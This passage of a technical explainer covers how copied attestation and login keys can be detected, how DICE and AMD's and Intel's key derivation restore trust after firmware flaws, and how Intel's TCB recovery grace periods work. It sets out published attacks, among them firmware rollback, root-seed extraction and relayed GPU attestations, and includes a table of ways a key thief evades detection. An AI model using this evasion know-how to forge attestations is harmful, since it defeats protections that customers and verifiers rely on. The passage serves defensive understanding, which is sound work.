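The researchers' bot issued forged attestations to the public from late October. The researchers announced the theft themselves on 28 October, so N was roughly zero, and Intel put the key on the revocation list twelve days later, on 9 November. A verifier that accepted lists up to 30 days old could have kept accepting the bot's forgeries until 9 December, 42 days after the announcement. Intel had known about the research before 28 October, though perhaps not which key the bot would use.

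Intel warned that the bot's sample checking tool would keep accepting the forgeries because of its stored revocation list, but gave no date when this would stop. A tool that enforced the list's next-update date would eventually have rejected the old copy. The bot's tool was only a demonstration, but ordinary verifiers store lists too. Intel's own software keeps the material it needs for checking attestations in memory and on disk to save time.

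Revocation would not have helped Secret Network, because the researchers extracted the blockchain's shared master key through a genuine machine, without needing a forged attestation or the provisioning key.

On Intel's support forum, a user called Elod pointed out in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK* that someone could copy the key from a processor, sell the processor second-hand, and use the key for forgeries months or years later. Even if the buyer locked the machine in a guarded room and refreshed the revocation list every hour, the list would not contain the key until somebody had reason to suspect it was compromised.

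## How can anyone tell that a key has been copied?

A signature from a copied key is identical to one from the real chip, so the evidence has to come from where, when and how often somebody uses the key, and from the other claims made alongside it. Each signal in the table below can expose a copy, but each also has innocent causes, and a careful thief can avoid producing most of these signals.

| Signal | Innocent cause | How a thief avoids it |
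|---|---|---|
| One identity is active in two places at once | A server processor runs protected machines for several customers | Switches off the real chip |
| An identity attests unusually often | A faulty service keeps restarting | Stays below the normal rate |
| An identity travels impossibly fast, say from London to New York in ten minutes | A VPN, or a wrong guess about where an internet address is | Connects through a computer near the real chip |
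| A counter goes backwards | Messages arrive out of order, or the chip is faulty | Signs a higher number |
| A report describes a configuration the real device cannot have | The verifier's reference data is out of date | Copies the details from a genuine report |

Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when there are many honest devices. Suppose a manufacturer monitors a million devices, and thieves have copied the keys of ten. If its alarm goes off on a given day for nine of those ten and for one in 10,000 honest devices, the manufacturer gets nine true alarms and about 100 false ones. An alarm is a good reason to investigate, but revoking a key at every alarm would cut off about 11 honest owners for each copied key it revoked.

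### Counters in login tokens

Login tokens have a built-in way to detect copies. The token keeps a counter, raises it at each login, and includes it in the signed reply. The website stores the last number it received and checks that the next is higher. The latest version of the login standard, which PPC Land's *webauthn level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* dates to 25 August 2026, still recommends the counter.

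Suppose a token's login counter and the website's record of it are both at 50 when a thief copies the token. The thief logs in with 51, and the website stores that number. When the owner next logs in, the real token also sends 51. The website detects a mismatch because the new number should be higher than the stored one. But W3C warns that the mismatch does not show whether the current login came from the original or the copy, and that a malfunction or two logins processed in the wrong order could also cause it.

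In *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023), Yadav and Seamons tried to trigger this alarm on ten popular websites and got a result from seven. Login.gov did not detect the copy, Facebook just refreshed the page, and the other five showed a general error, such as GitHub's "Security key authentication failed". None mentioned that somebody might have copied the token.

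The researchers then showed GitHub's message to 80 people in an online survey, and none thought of an attack. People blamed dust, a bad USB port or a temporary bug. In a laboratory study, 20 people met the same error while logging in, and nobody suspected a copy, even though the researchers had told them to watch for attacks. Nine tried again and got in. In the example above, the owner's second attempt would send 52, which the website accepts. The other 11 planned to log in some other way, such as by text message, and register the token again.

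*Signature counters* (2023) argues that a website that checks the counter has to lock the account and investigate every mismatch, because a thief who gets an error will just raise the number and retry. Its author had only seen websites treat a mismatch as a passing glitch, and had never heard of an attack being detected with a counter. Copying a token is rare and difficult, so the lack of known detections doesn't prove that counters are useless. Yadav and Seamons cite an attack on Google's Titan token that took ten hours and $12,000 of equipment. They also found that a thief with brief access to the real token can run its counter ahead, which lets the copy log in several times without a mismatch.

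Many tokens save memory by using one counter for every website. *True2F* (2018), a design for a more secure token, points out that this can hide a copy from websites that do not compare records. If the thief logs in to a bank with counter value 51 while the owner logs in to other sites ten times, the owner's next visit to the bank sends 61, and the bank sees nothing odd. The shared counter also harms privacy, because websites that do compare records can use it to recognise the same token.

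The counter is disappearing anyway. Many people now use passkeys, login keys that Apple, Google or Microsoft can copy to all of a user's devices. Synced passkeys have no counter, because its value would have to match on every device at all times. *Passkey has a theft detection feature*, a blog post, accuses the three companies of breaking the feature. But syncing also means that a user who loses a phone no longer loses the key.

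### Cloned phone subscriptions

Mobile networks can notice a copied key more easily than most websites can, because one company sees every connection. In 2025 the Polish research lab Security Explorations tested whether mobile networks do notice copies.

An eSIM is a phone subscription in the form of a file, which the operator sends to a secure chip in the phone. The chip first uses its own private key and certificate to prove that it is genuine, much as in attestation. Security Explorations' *eSIM security* describes how the lab extracted this key from a card made by Kigen. Without needing the card again, the lab used the one stolen identity to download subscriptions it had bought from operators including AT&T, Vodafone and China Mobile, and could read the secrets inside. It is unusual for one chip to download subscriptions from operators on several continents, but the lab saw no sign that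 any operator's server had detected this.

On 4 July 2025 the lab put identical copies of one Orange Poland subscription into two phones. When the second phone was turned on, it began receiving the subscriber's calls and texts, and the first stopped receiving them. The network did not block either phone. After the second phone was turned off, the first reconnected and worked again, but it never received the texts that had gone to the second. The lab confirmed that a cloned eSIM could be used to break into a Gmail account, because Google sends login codes by text.

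(The test used an extra eSIM that mirrors a main number. The main SIM card still received copies of the messages, so that subscriber would have had a clue.)

The same identity appeared in two phones, which is the clearest signal in the table, but the network apparently treated it as a customer reconnecting. This was one test on one network, and others may be stricter. Detection also only helps if someone acts on it. Kigen learned of the stolen key in March 2025, but the revocation list named in its certificates was still empty in June 2026.

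### Keys that change with every use

A counter is weak because a thief can predict it, so Yadav and Seamons propose replacing it with a random value. The website already sends the token a fresh random number at each login. The token would store a hash of that number and return it at the next login.

| Event | Value shown | Value expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner logs in | A | A | Accepted, next value is B |
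| Thief copies the token | | | The copy also holds B |
| Thief logs in | B | B | Accepted, next value is C |
| Owner logs in | B | C | Rejected |

If the owner had logged in first, the website would have rejected the thief instead. Either way, the second one to try to log in exposes the copy. Whoever is rejected can't get in by trying again, because nobody can guess the missing value. The website keeps a short list of recent values so that a dropped connection doesn't cause a false alarm.

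An attestation key could change in a similar way. At each contact, the chip would generate a new key pair, sign the new public key with the old private key, and register it with the verifier. A copy would generate a different new key, so its key would immediately differ from the chip's. The AMD and NVIDIA attestation keys described earlier change with the firmware but not with use, so a copy stays valid until the firmware changes. Changing keys at each contact would require memory that the chip can rewrite many times and that its owner cannot restore to an earlier state.

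How long would detection take? Suppose the real device reports *a* times a day on average and the thief *b* times, both at random moments, and all verifiers share one record. The copy comes to light once both have made contact, so the time to detection is the longer of two waits. The two waits average 1/a and 1/b, and the shorter of them averages 1/(a + b). Subtracting the shorter wait from the sum leaves the longer one:

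T = 1/a + 1/b − 1/(a + b)

Before that, the verifiers accept an average of b/a false attestations.

| Real device reports | Thief reports | Average time to detection | False attestations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 200 times a day | 1 day | 200 |
| Once a day | Once a day | 1.5 days | 1 |
| Once a day | Once in 30 days | 30 days | 0.03 |
| Once in 30 days | 200 times a day | 30 days | 6,000 |
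| Never | 200 times a day | Never | No limit |

If a device's key keeps changing, a thief who seldom uses a copy takes a long time to catch but gains almost nothing, because by then the real device has usually reported and made the copy useless. With an ordinary key, the same thief would succeed every time and raise little suspicion. A thief can still benefit from copying a changing key if they need only one false attestation and make it within minutes of copying the key.

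A mismatch does not show which device is the original, so the verifier has to stop trusting both until the owner can prove it by some other means.

### How a thief avoids detection

The last row of the table matters most for attestation. A thief who steals a key from somebody else cannot control when the real device reports, but an owner who copies the key from their own chip can unplug the chip and let the copy report in its place. Only the copy then reports, so there is no mismatch even if the key changes every time. The chip also doesn't seem to be missing, because the copy continues its reports. The owner could even run thousands of false machines by having one computer hold the current key and sign for all of them.

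A fleet of devices sharing a copied key would attest far more often than one chip should, but its owner can hide this by spreading the attestations across verifiers. Suppose each verifier investigates any chip that attests to it more than 50 times a day. A thief who needs 200 attestations a day can make 40 at each of five verifiers without being investigated. If the verifiers pooled their records, they would see all 200.

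A central log would make it possible to detect a copied key, but whoever runs it would learn which organisations use which chips, and when. For a company renting GPUs, that could reveal a large training run to a competitor. For a person's phone, it would recreate the tracking that anonymous attestation was meant to prevent.

*A Direct Anonymous Attestation Scheme for Embedded Devices* (Ge and Tate, 2007) describes a compromise between anonymity and detecting copied keys. As with a named base in direct anonymous attestation, a chip sends a verifier the same tag each time, but the tag can also be made to change each day. The verifier can count how often a tag appears during the day and refuse service to a chip that attests suspiciously often. Nobody can connect one day's tag to the next day's.

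Because the tag depends on the verifier's name, the thief with five verifiers would still escape detection. If the tag depended only on the date, verifiers could combine their counts, but they could also track each device across services for a day. A shorter period protects privacy better but resets the thief's count more often.

### A GPU attestation from another computer

An attacker can also misuse a GPU's attestation without copying the GPU's key. Chuang and colleagues did this by passing off an attestation from another computer's GPU as their own. The applications they attacked used dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software on protected machines.

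The GPU's signature, certificates and measurements were all genuine, so no check of the GPU's key could have revealed the problem. The customer had evidence that the processor and the GPU were each sound, but also needed to know that they were in the same computer.

Normally, protected software on the processor can provide that connection. It checks the GPU, sets up an encrypted link to it, and includes the GPU's identity in the processor's own attestation. But a thief who can forge the processor's attestation can also forge the GPU's identity in it. It would be safer if the GPU also signed the identity of the processor it was connected to. The signature from a GPU in somebody else's computer would then identify the wrong processor, so a thief could only use a false processor with a GPU of their own.

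The verifier also has to check that the attested machine is the one at the other end of its connection. *TEE Anchor* describes attackers who relay a genuine machine's attestation over their own connection to the verifier. A nonce does not prevent this, because the genuine machine will answer it. Better designs put the certificate for the encrypted connection into the attestation, so the attacker also needs that certificate's private key.

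### Tying a chip to a place or an owner

Because a copied key is so hard to detect in use, some services now keep an allow list of individual processors in places they trust, and reject keys copied from any other chip. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every blockchain network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail either already had such admission controls or added them.

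Somebody has to decide which chips go on the list. Proof of Cloud is an alliance of organisations that keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Its plan has three levels:

- People visit and confirm that a provider controls a particular machine.
- A TPM in the data centre provides cryptographic evidence of where the machine is.
- Equipment monitors the machine continuously.

*Physical integrity* reports that only the visits were in operation, that checking processors one at a time does not scale, and that the public could not yet query the register. New entries need a majority vote of the members, which makes it harder for one dishonest member to add a false entry but also delays legitimate entries.

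Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let a machine's owner sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. *Physical integrity* described the tools for this as not yet available, but the more recent *TEE Anchor* reports that Intel supplies them with its attestation software. The endorsements work only with Intel's chips. AMD has a separate system, meant for cloud providers, in which a provider's processors sign with a key that AMD certifies for that provider.

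*TEE Anchor* (its author, Ao Sakurai, works at the Japanese company Acompany) is a similar design that covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors.

1. The organisation reads the processor's permanent identifier from evidence that the chip maker has signed.
2. It issues its own certificate containing that identifier and publishes it.
3. A verifier checks the machine's attestation in the usual way, then checks the organisation's certificate.
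4. The verifier compares the identifiers in the two and accepts the machine only if they match.

The certificate uses the permanent identifier because attestation keys change with updates. If the organisation sells a machine or suspects a break-in, it can revoke its own certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

Sakurai ran each operation at least 200 times. The extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds with Intel's TDX, or 36% on top of the ordinary check, and about 5.5 milliseconds with SGX. The SGX check was 4.5% of the total because that test used a remote Microsoft service, which took much longer. Registering a machine took no more than 7.1 milliseconds, and checking the organisation's revocation list added less than 1 millisecond. The Arm tests used an emulator because no suitable hardware was available.

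So little computation is needed. The tests did not measure the more demanding work of guarding the machines and keeping the list correct. The design also assumes that nobody copied a processor's key before the organisation acquired it. A key copied by a previous owner carries the same permanent identifier, so after the organisation lists the processor, the thief's forgeries pass both checks. Sakurai recommends resetting a machine before using it, where the hardware allows this, and wants future chips to have identifiers that an owner can change.

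### Trusting the operator again

Attestation was supposed to let customers use a machine without trusting the company that runs it, but an allow list requires them to trust that company's guards, staff and purchasing, and its honesty about which machines it controls. One reader of *Physical integrity* objected that this amounts to giving up on the hardware and trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that the hardware's protections fail when an attacker has physical access to the machine, and that those companies are good at keeping attackers away from machines.

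The reply is reasonable for ordinary customers. A large cloud company would have to send people into its own data centre with equipment to attack its own processors, and risk one of them talking. That is much harder than reading unprotected memory, so the hardware still adds some protection. It adds less against a government that can give the company secret orders. *Physical integrity* notes that in 2023 the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and can forbid the recipient to disclose the demand.

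Using several operators can reduce the need to trust any one of them. If they all run the same job, a single honest operator is enough to reveal that another has returned a false result. But each additional operator who holds a secret is another who could leak it.

None of this helps if the operator is the suspected thief. A company can truthfully certify that it owns a processor, copy the key in its own building, and use the copy to attest from anywhere. The location checks some people propose for exported AI chips therefore cannot rely on the owner's statements.

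## How can a device get a new identity after its firmware is compromised?

After the manufacturer revokes a copied key, the real device needs a new one before it can attest again. If the key leaked through a firmware flaw, the manufacturer can fix the flaw, but the thief must not be able to work out the new key. Verifiers also need a reason to believe that the new key belongs to a genuine device.

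Many chips therefore compute their attestation key each time they start, from a root secret that ordinary firmware cannot read. A standard design is the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), set out in the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024).

1. The first code to run reads the root secret, which is different in every chip. Only the manufacturer can change this code, and on simpler chips nobody can.
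2. The code hashes the next piece of firmware to get its measurement.
3. It mixes the root secret with the measurement to make a derived secret.
4. It erases its own copies of the root secret and blocks access to the original until the chip restarts.
5. It passes the derived secret to the firmware it measured, and starts that firmware.

The formula for the third step is

D = HMAC(U, H(F))

where U is the root secret, F is the firmware, H is a hash function, and HMAC is a kind of hash that needs a secret key as well as a message. Nobody can compute D without U, or work backwards from D to U. The firmware then calculates its attestation key from D by a fixed recipe, so the same D always gives the same key.

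The Trusted Computing Group also requires that a chip in debugging mode block access to the root secret. Ermolov used this kind of state to attack Gemini Lake.

### One chip, two boots

Suppose version 1 of the firmware has a flaw that lets an attacker read the derived secret, and the manufacturer releases version 2 to fix it. The four-digit codes below are made up, and real ones are much longer.

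| | Boot with version 1 | Boot with version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Root secret U | 9c27 | 9c27 |
| Measurement H(F) | 3a91 | c07e |
| Derived secret D | 58d2 | e613 |
| Attestation key | computed from 58d2 | computed from e613 |

The thief has 58d2 and can probably get both versions of the firmware and calculate their measurements. But computing e613 requires U, and version 1 could not leak U because the first code had blocked access to it before version 1 started. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) explains that any change to the measured firmware produces a different derived secret, which nobody outside the chip can predict.

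Restarting the chip without updating its firmware doesn't give it a new identity, because the same firmware produces 58d2 again. Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, a more detailed version of the design, also lets a manufacturer include a counter when deriving the keys, so the manufacturer can change a device's keys without changing its firmware. That could help if an attacker physically extracted the key from memory and there was no firmware flaw to fix.

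The thief can still sign reports with the old key. But the key's certificate contains version 1's measurement, so a verifier will reject the reports once it removes version 1 from its list of acceptable firmware. The verifier cannot wait for the certificate to expire. A chip has no reliable clock when it starts, so Pigweed sets the expiry date to the last day of 9999.

### Leaks lower down

Most devices start in several stages, such as a bootloader, an operating system and then an application. Each stage can repeat the calculation with its own derived secret in place of the root secret. In simplified form,

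D<sub>n+1</sub> = HMAC(D<sub>n</sub>, H(F<sub>n+1</sub>))

Each stage must destroy or lock its secret before it starts the next stage. The leaked secret determines how much an attacker gains and which update repairs the damage.

| Secret that leaks | What the thief can pose as | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| The application's | That application on this device | The application, or any stage below it |
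| The operating system's | Any application on that operating system | The operating system or the bootloader |
| The bootloader's | Any operating system and application on that bootloader | The bootloader |
| The root secret | Any software at all | No update helps |

If the operating system leaked its secret, for example, updating the application does not help, because the thief can measure the new version and compute its key from the operating system's secret.

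Updating a low stage also changes every key above it, so manufacturers have good reason to keep the lowest stages small and change them rarely.

### Certifying the new key

To an outsider, the new attestation key looks unrelated to the old one, so someone has to certify it. The Trusted Computing Group leaves the method to manufacturers. The most convenient method is to give the device a second key that never changes.

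In Pigweed's profile, the first code computes this stable key pair directly from the root secret, and the manufacturer certifies its public key once, in the factory. Each time the device starts, the first code uses the stable private key to sign a certificate for the key that depends on the firmware. It includes the firmware's measurement in the certificate, then destroys its copy of the stable private key before any other firmware runs.

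A device that restarts with version 2 therefore has a certificate for its new key almost at once, without contacting anyone. The thief cannot make such a certificate, because version 1 never had the stable private key. Similarly, NVIDIA's H100 has a permanent Device Identity Key that certifies an attestation key tied to the firmware.

*A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (2022) describes a variant with a less permanent identity. A small piece of firmware runs straight after the first code and computes two key pairs. The DeviceID depends only on that firmware's derived secret, while the alias key also depends on the application's measurement. The DeviceID certifies the alias key, and the application receives only the alias key.

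The manufacturer can then fix the application without changing the DeviceID. But a flaw in the small piece of firmware could leak the DeviceID's private key. Fixing that flaw changes the DeviceID, so the factory certificate no longer matches it.

AI chips can have the same difficulty. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes a prototype built on an AI accelerator, in which a new bootloader changes the chip's identity and an update certificate has to link the old identity to the new one. Such a link is fine for a routine update, but after a key theft it is safe only if the stolen key is not enough to sign the certificate. Otherwise, the thief could link the old identity to their own key.

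### Data the device has already encrypted

If a device encrypts its disk with a key that depends on the exact firmware, a firmware update changes the key and the device can no longer read the disk.

Pigweed therefore derives a separate secret for encryption, using only inputs that stay the same across firmware versions. But if this secret leaks, a firmware update does not repair the leak, because the new version computes the same secret and the attacker can still use it.

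A better arrangement, which Pigweed describes as optional, lets newer firmware compute the keys of older versions but not the reverse. It needs extra hardware. After an update, the device decrypts its data with the old key and re-encrypts it with the new one. AMD uses the same one-way arrangement for attestation.

### AMD's chain of hashes

AMD's first processors with encrypted virtual machines signed attestation reports with a fixed key, the Chip Endorsement Key (CEK), and included the firmware version only as a number in the report. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how an attacker could roll such a chip back to old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key, and sign reports listing any firmware version. AMD could fix the flaw in new firmware, but the chip would keep using the stolen key.

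AMD introduced the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) with Milan, the third generation of its EPYC server processors. This key depends on the firmware's security version number, a counter from 0 to 255 that AMD raises when it fixes a security flaw. (Intel also links its processors' keys to version numbers.) Each updatable part of the firmware has its own number, but one is enough to explain the scheme.

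The chip treats its root seed as the value for version 255 and hashes its way down:

T<sub>255</sub> = root seed

T<sub>v−1</sub> = Hash(T<sub>v</sub>)

The value for version v, T<sub>v</sub>, is the root seed hashed 255 − v times. To get the seed for that version's signing key, the chip adds zeros to the front of T<sub>v</sub> and hashes the result once more.

| Version | Hashes from the root seed | Value |
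|---|---|---|
| 12 | 243 | T<sub>12</sub> |
| 11 | 244 | T<sub>11</sub> = Hash(T<sub>12</sub>) |
| 10 | 245 | T<sub>10</sub> = Hash(T<sub>11</sub>) |

If the chip has version 12 installed, the first code locks away the root seed and passes the firmware the seed for version 12's signing key and the value T<sub>11</sub>. The firmware can hash T<sub>11</sub> to get T<sub>10</sub> and use that to compute version 10's signing key. If the chip has version 10 installed, the firmware receives version 10's key seed and T<sub>9</sub>. To compute version 12's key, it would have to run the hash backwards, which nobody knows how to do.

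enclaive's *AMD SEV PKI* explains that the older keys allow secrets to move from one version to the next during an update. Asad and colleagues add that AMD takes some time to publish certificates for new keys, so a chip that has just installed version 12 can keep signing with version 10's key for a while.

Suppose an attacker uses a flaw in firmware version 10 to copy everything the firmware can read. The attacker can then sign as version 10 or any older version. AMD fixes the flaw in version 12, and verifiers start to require at least version 12. They now reject signatures made with the stolen keys, and reinstalling version 10 on the chip yields only those same keys.

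If the flaw is in version 12, the thief gets the keys for version 12 and every earlier version. A verifier that still accepts version 10 is therefore also exposed to leaks from every later version. It has to set its minimum above the newest flawed version, which here means 13. A thief who copies only a finished signing key gets only that key, because the extra hash prevents working back from it to the chain.

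An AMD attestation report lists several firmware versions, including the one now running and the one used to derive the signing key. The verifier must apply its minimum to the signing key's version, which AMD also records in the key's certificate, because a thief with an old key can write any number as the version now running.

### AMD's certificates

AMD runs an online service that certifies these keys. According to IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*, each certificate covers one physical processor with one combination of firmware versions. A verifier sends the service the chip's identifier and version numbers from the report, and the service returns the matching certificate.

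The identifier stays the same through every update. Shen and Qin explain that it comes from the old fixed key, which AMD kept in its newer chips so they could still run older virtual machines. An AMD chip therefore has a permanent identity and a changing key, much like the DICE designs. However, AMD's service connects the two, and the chip does not have to sign anything.

A verifier supplies only an identifier and version numbers, and the service returns a public key. AMD must therefore have some way to find out each chip's public keys, perhaps by keeping a copy of the chip's seed. Any such copies would need as much protection as the seeds in the chips, for the same reason that Intel's store of provisioning keys needs protection.

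### The root seed of EPYC Milan

Anyone who obtains the root seed can start at the top of the chain and compute the key for every firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released. Researchers had already used physical attacks to extract root seeds from several generations of AMD processors. In May 2026, Shen and Qin reported extracting one from Milan using only software. They combined a known flaw in old firmware with a hardware weakness that left the secret fuses protected against reading but not properly against writing. This let them forge valid attestations for any firmware version.

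AMD fixed the firmware flaw in 2021, but reinstalling the old firmware still let the researchers reach the root seed, from which the new keys can also be derived. This defeated the hash chain, which was meant to limit anyone running old firmware to old keys that verifiers reject. A Milan owner could extract the seed once, install the latest firmware, and pass every version check with forged reports from then on.

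Each attack still compromises only one chip, because every Milan processor has its own seed. But it needs no laboratory, so the cost of repeating it on another chip (c in the earlier formula) is low.

Theft of a chip's root seed may also endanger the VLEK, the key that AMD certifies for a cloud provider instead of a single chip. enclaive explains that AMD keeps separate seeds for each provider's VLEKs. According to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), providers request certificates and "hash sticks", AMD's name for hash chains, from its service. Shen and Qin note that the chip's own VCEK protects the VLEK during delivery. A thief with the chip's root seed might therefore be able to intercept the VLEK, although they do not report trying this.

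A derivation closer to DICE would have prevented part of the attack. AMD's key derivation depends on the firmware's version number, so unauthorised firmware that an attacker gets to run with a high version number receives the key for that version. If the chip also mixed in a measurement of the firmware, the unauthorised firmware would receive a different key. Shen and Qin suggest this remedy for one of their two extraction methods. The other method recovers the seed itself, so AMD would also have to protect the fuses properly.

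Using measurements would also have drawbacks. Newer firmware could no longer compute older keys, and two AMD builds with the same version number would produce different keys.

### AMD's replies

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, covers the first half of the Milan attack, running unauthorised code, and calls it "a legacy attack that was previously mitigated in 2021". Shen and Qin had reported the second half, extracting the seed, on 8 April. AMD replied by email three weeks later that its expert saw no need for action, because an attacker would first have to exploit the earlier flaw.

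That is reasonable for a server whose owner wants to protect it and keeps modern firmware on it. It does not deal with an owner who installs the old firmware deliberately. Shen and Qin point out that Milan's first code is permanent and has no protection against a return to older firmware. (Some chips use fuses to block this.)

On 11 August AMD published another bulletin thanking Shen, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026). It describes an attack that "requires physical access and falls outside the SEV-SNP threat model", though AMD issued extra protections. AMD is probably responding to a different report from the one on Shen and Qin's Milan attack, which they describe as software-only. The bulletin's first fixes date from November 2025, two months before Shen and Qin told AMD about any part of the Milan attack, and the fixes also cover later generations of EPYC. The server maker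 Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) describes a flaw that returns if someone reinstalls firmware from before a 2024 patch.

Both cases raise the question of whether returning a server to old firmware requires physical access. Shen and Qin did it on their test machine through the server's built-in management controller, which administrators use for remote maintenance. This makes their description the more convincing one for Milan. The question doesn't matter if the suspected thief owns the server, because an owner has both physical and remote access.

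The August bulletin also describes a fix that can leave the signing key unchanged. AMD says the Milan update did not raise the bootloader's version number, and instead lists a flag in the attestation report. If none of the other version numbers rose either, an updated chip has the same signing key as before. A verifier can use the flag to identify honest machines that have the fix, but a thief who already has the key can set the flag in a forged report.

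### After the root secret is gone

AMD could revoke the certificates of a Milan chip whose seed had leaked, but it would first have to identify the affected chips. Neither of AMD's two notices mentions revoking certificates. A cautious verifier can either refuse all Milan processors, including those of honest owners, or accept them only from operators it trusts to have kept the old firmware off them.

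According to Pigweed, some hardware may let the manufacturer write a new root secret. The manufacturer would need physical possession of the chip, as it would after the theft of a shared key.

New firmware cannot give a device a secure new identity if an attacker has stolen its root secret. The chip computes its next key from only the root secret and the new firmware's measurement or version number, which the attacker can get from the update itself. The attacker can therefore compute the new key as soon as the manufacturer releases the fix. Layered derivation lets a device recover from the theft of a derived key only if the root secret is still safe.

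## How does Intel restore trust in processors after a flaw, and how long does it take?

Intel, like AMD, ties its processors' keys to firmware versions, so a processor gets a new key when its owner installs a security fix. This is part of TCB recovery, the process of moving machines and verifiers to the fixed version. Intel aims to carry out a TCB recovery about twice a year. An operator can often do its part with one update and a restart, but under Intel's default data, unpatched machines still pass attestation for 12 months after a flaw becomes public.

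### A new key for each version

TEE.fail copied a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which certifies a processor's attestation keys. Intel defines each PCK as unique to one processor, or one multi-processor machine, and to the version of its trusted computing base.

Anati (2016), in *TEE*, a talk by an Intel engineer, outlines how the key changes. The processor puts its root key and the security version numbers of its updatable firmware through a one-way function:

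PCK = Derive(root key, version numbers)

As with AMD's keys, raising any security version number produces a different PCK, which old firmware cannot compute. The key that encrypts stored data also changes, but patched firmware can still read data encrypted before the update.

Intel can certify a new PCK without relying on the old one. The processors in a server agree on random platform keys and send Intel an encrypted copy when the operator registers the machine. Intel can then compute the public half of the PCK for each version and issue a certificate for it. Operators can choose a form of registration in which Intel discards its copy afterwards, but they must then resend the keys after a recovery.

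### Who has to act

1. Intel writes the fix and raises the version number. The fix may be in the processor's microcode (its internal, updatable instructions), in its startup code, or in the TDX module, the Intel software that manages protected virtual machines.
2. If the fix has to load before the operating system, the maker of the server or its main board puts it into a new BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine.
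3. The cloud operator installs the update and, in most cases, restarts the machine. The processor computes its new PCK.
4. The operator registers the machine with Intel again, unless only the TDX module changed, and downloads the new certificates.
5. Intel publishes a signed list for each processor model, called TCB Info, which gives a status for each version.
6. The verifier downloads the list and decides which statuses to accept.

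Step 2 can delay everyone after it, because an operator cannot build the BIOS itself. Some flaws can be fixed without this step. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* marks certain microcode fixes as loadable from the running operating system, although the operator has to shut down every SGX program and start it again. An operator with suitable software can also replace the TDX module without a restart. But for one earlier SGX flaw, Intel warned that loading the microcode from the operating system would not fix it.

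Step 4 is easy to miss. If the operator does not re-register a multi-processor server, Intel may have no certificate to give it for the new version.

### From version numbers to a status

TCB Info lists combinations of version numbers, starting with the newest. The verifier takes the numbers from the machine's PCK certificate and goes down the list until it finds an entry where every number is at least as high as the entry requires. The real list has 17 numbers per entry. Here is a made-up one with three:

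| Entry | Microcode | Startup module | Certifying software | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 13 | UpToDate |
| 2 | 11 | 3 | 13 | OutOfDate |
| 3 | 11 | 2 | 11 | OutOfDate |

A machine with the numbers 12, 2 and 13 has the newest microcode, but its startup module is too old for the first two entries, so it matches the third and is out of date. Someone who steals an old PCK cannot raise these numbers, because they are part of the certificate that Intel signed.

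Intel defines seven statuses:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The machine has every fix that the list enforces |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The firmware is current, but the protected program may need defences of its own |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The firmware is current, but the machine may need different settings |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of the above |
| OutOfDate | The machine lacks a fix |
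| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The machine lacks a fix and may need different settings |
| Revoked | The machine is not trustworthy at this version |

A fully patched machine can therefore still fall short of "UpToDate". One common reason is hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a processor core and makes some leaks easier. For some flaws, Intel reports "ConfigurationNeeded" whenever hyper-threading is on. When Intel reports "SWHardeningNeeded", its data cannot show whether the program already has the defences it needs, so the verifier has to find that out from the program itself.

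None of these statuses stops a machine or forces a verifier to reject it. Intel expects some verifiers to accept an "OutOfDate" machine that lacks only a minor fix. CyberLink's PowerDVD, which uses SGX to protect the keys for Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, accepted out-of-date machines because making customers update their BIOS was impractical, so Intel's recovery could not protect it. SGX.Fail reports that researchers extracted attestation keys from an outdated machine and used them to obtain the disc keys.

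A verifier can be more selective by checking the security advisories listed with the status. Until a release in late 2025, however, Intel's checking software could omit advisories about the TDX module from that list. The status was still correct, but a verifier that accepted "OutOfDate" unless a particular advisory was listed might have accepted a machine it should have rejected.

### "Early" and "standard" data

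Intel publishes more than one valid version of TCB Info at a time. A verifier that requests "early" data normally gets the new version on the day Intel discloses the flaw. A verifier that requests "standard" data, or does not specify, gets the same version 12 months later, and until then it can still rate a machine without the fix as "UpToDate".

Grace periods date from when SGX used anonymous EPID attestations, and the company relying on a machine often did not control it and could not update it. According to Intel, some software companies wanted a longer grace period and others wanted none, but its attestation service could apply only one policy to everyone. With the newer system, DCAP, each verifier can choose its own policy.

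The default period has also grown. Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, writing for the security company Fortanix, says that valid lists used to be at most six weeks apart. For the recovery of March 2024 the gap was six months, and for that of November 2024 it was 12. These are the dates for the next three:

| Recovery | "Early" data enforces the fixes | "Standard" data enforces the fixes |
|---|---|---|
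| TCB-R 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| TCB-R 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| TCB-R 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

On 1 March 2026, a verifier using the default was still enforcing the November 2024 recovery and did not check whether a machine had the fixes from any of these three. With two recoveries a year and a 12-month delay, there will normally be about two sets of published flaws that a machine can leave unfixed without being penalised under the default data. Many of these flaws will not let anyone steal a key, but a dishonest operator waiting for one that does will have many to search through.

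Stored copies add to the delay. TCB Info expires after 30 days, so a verifier that downloaded the old list just before the change can use it for another month. Some operators deliberately keep using the old list to gain time to patch. A verifier can also use Intel's software to set a separate grace period for each service, or to accept expired data.

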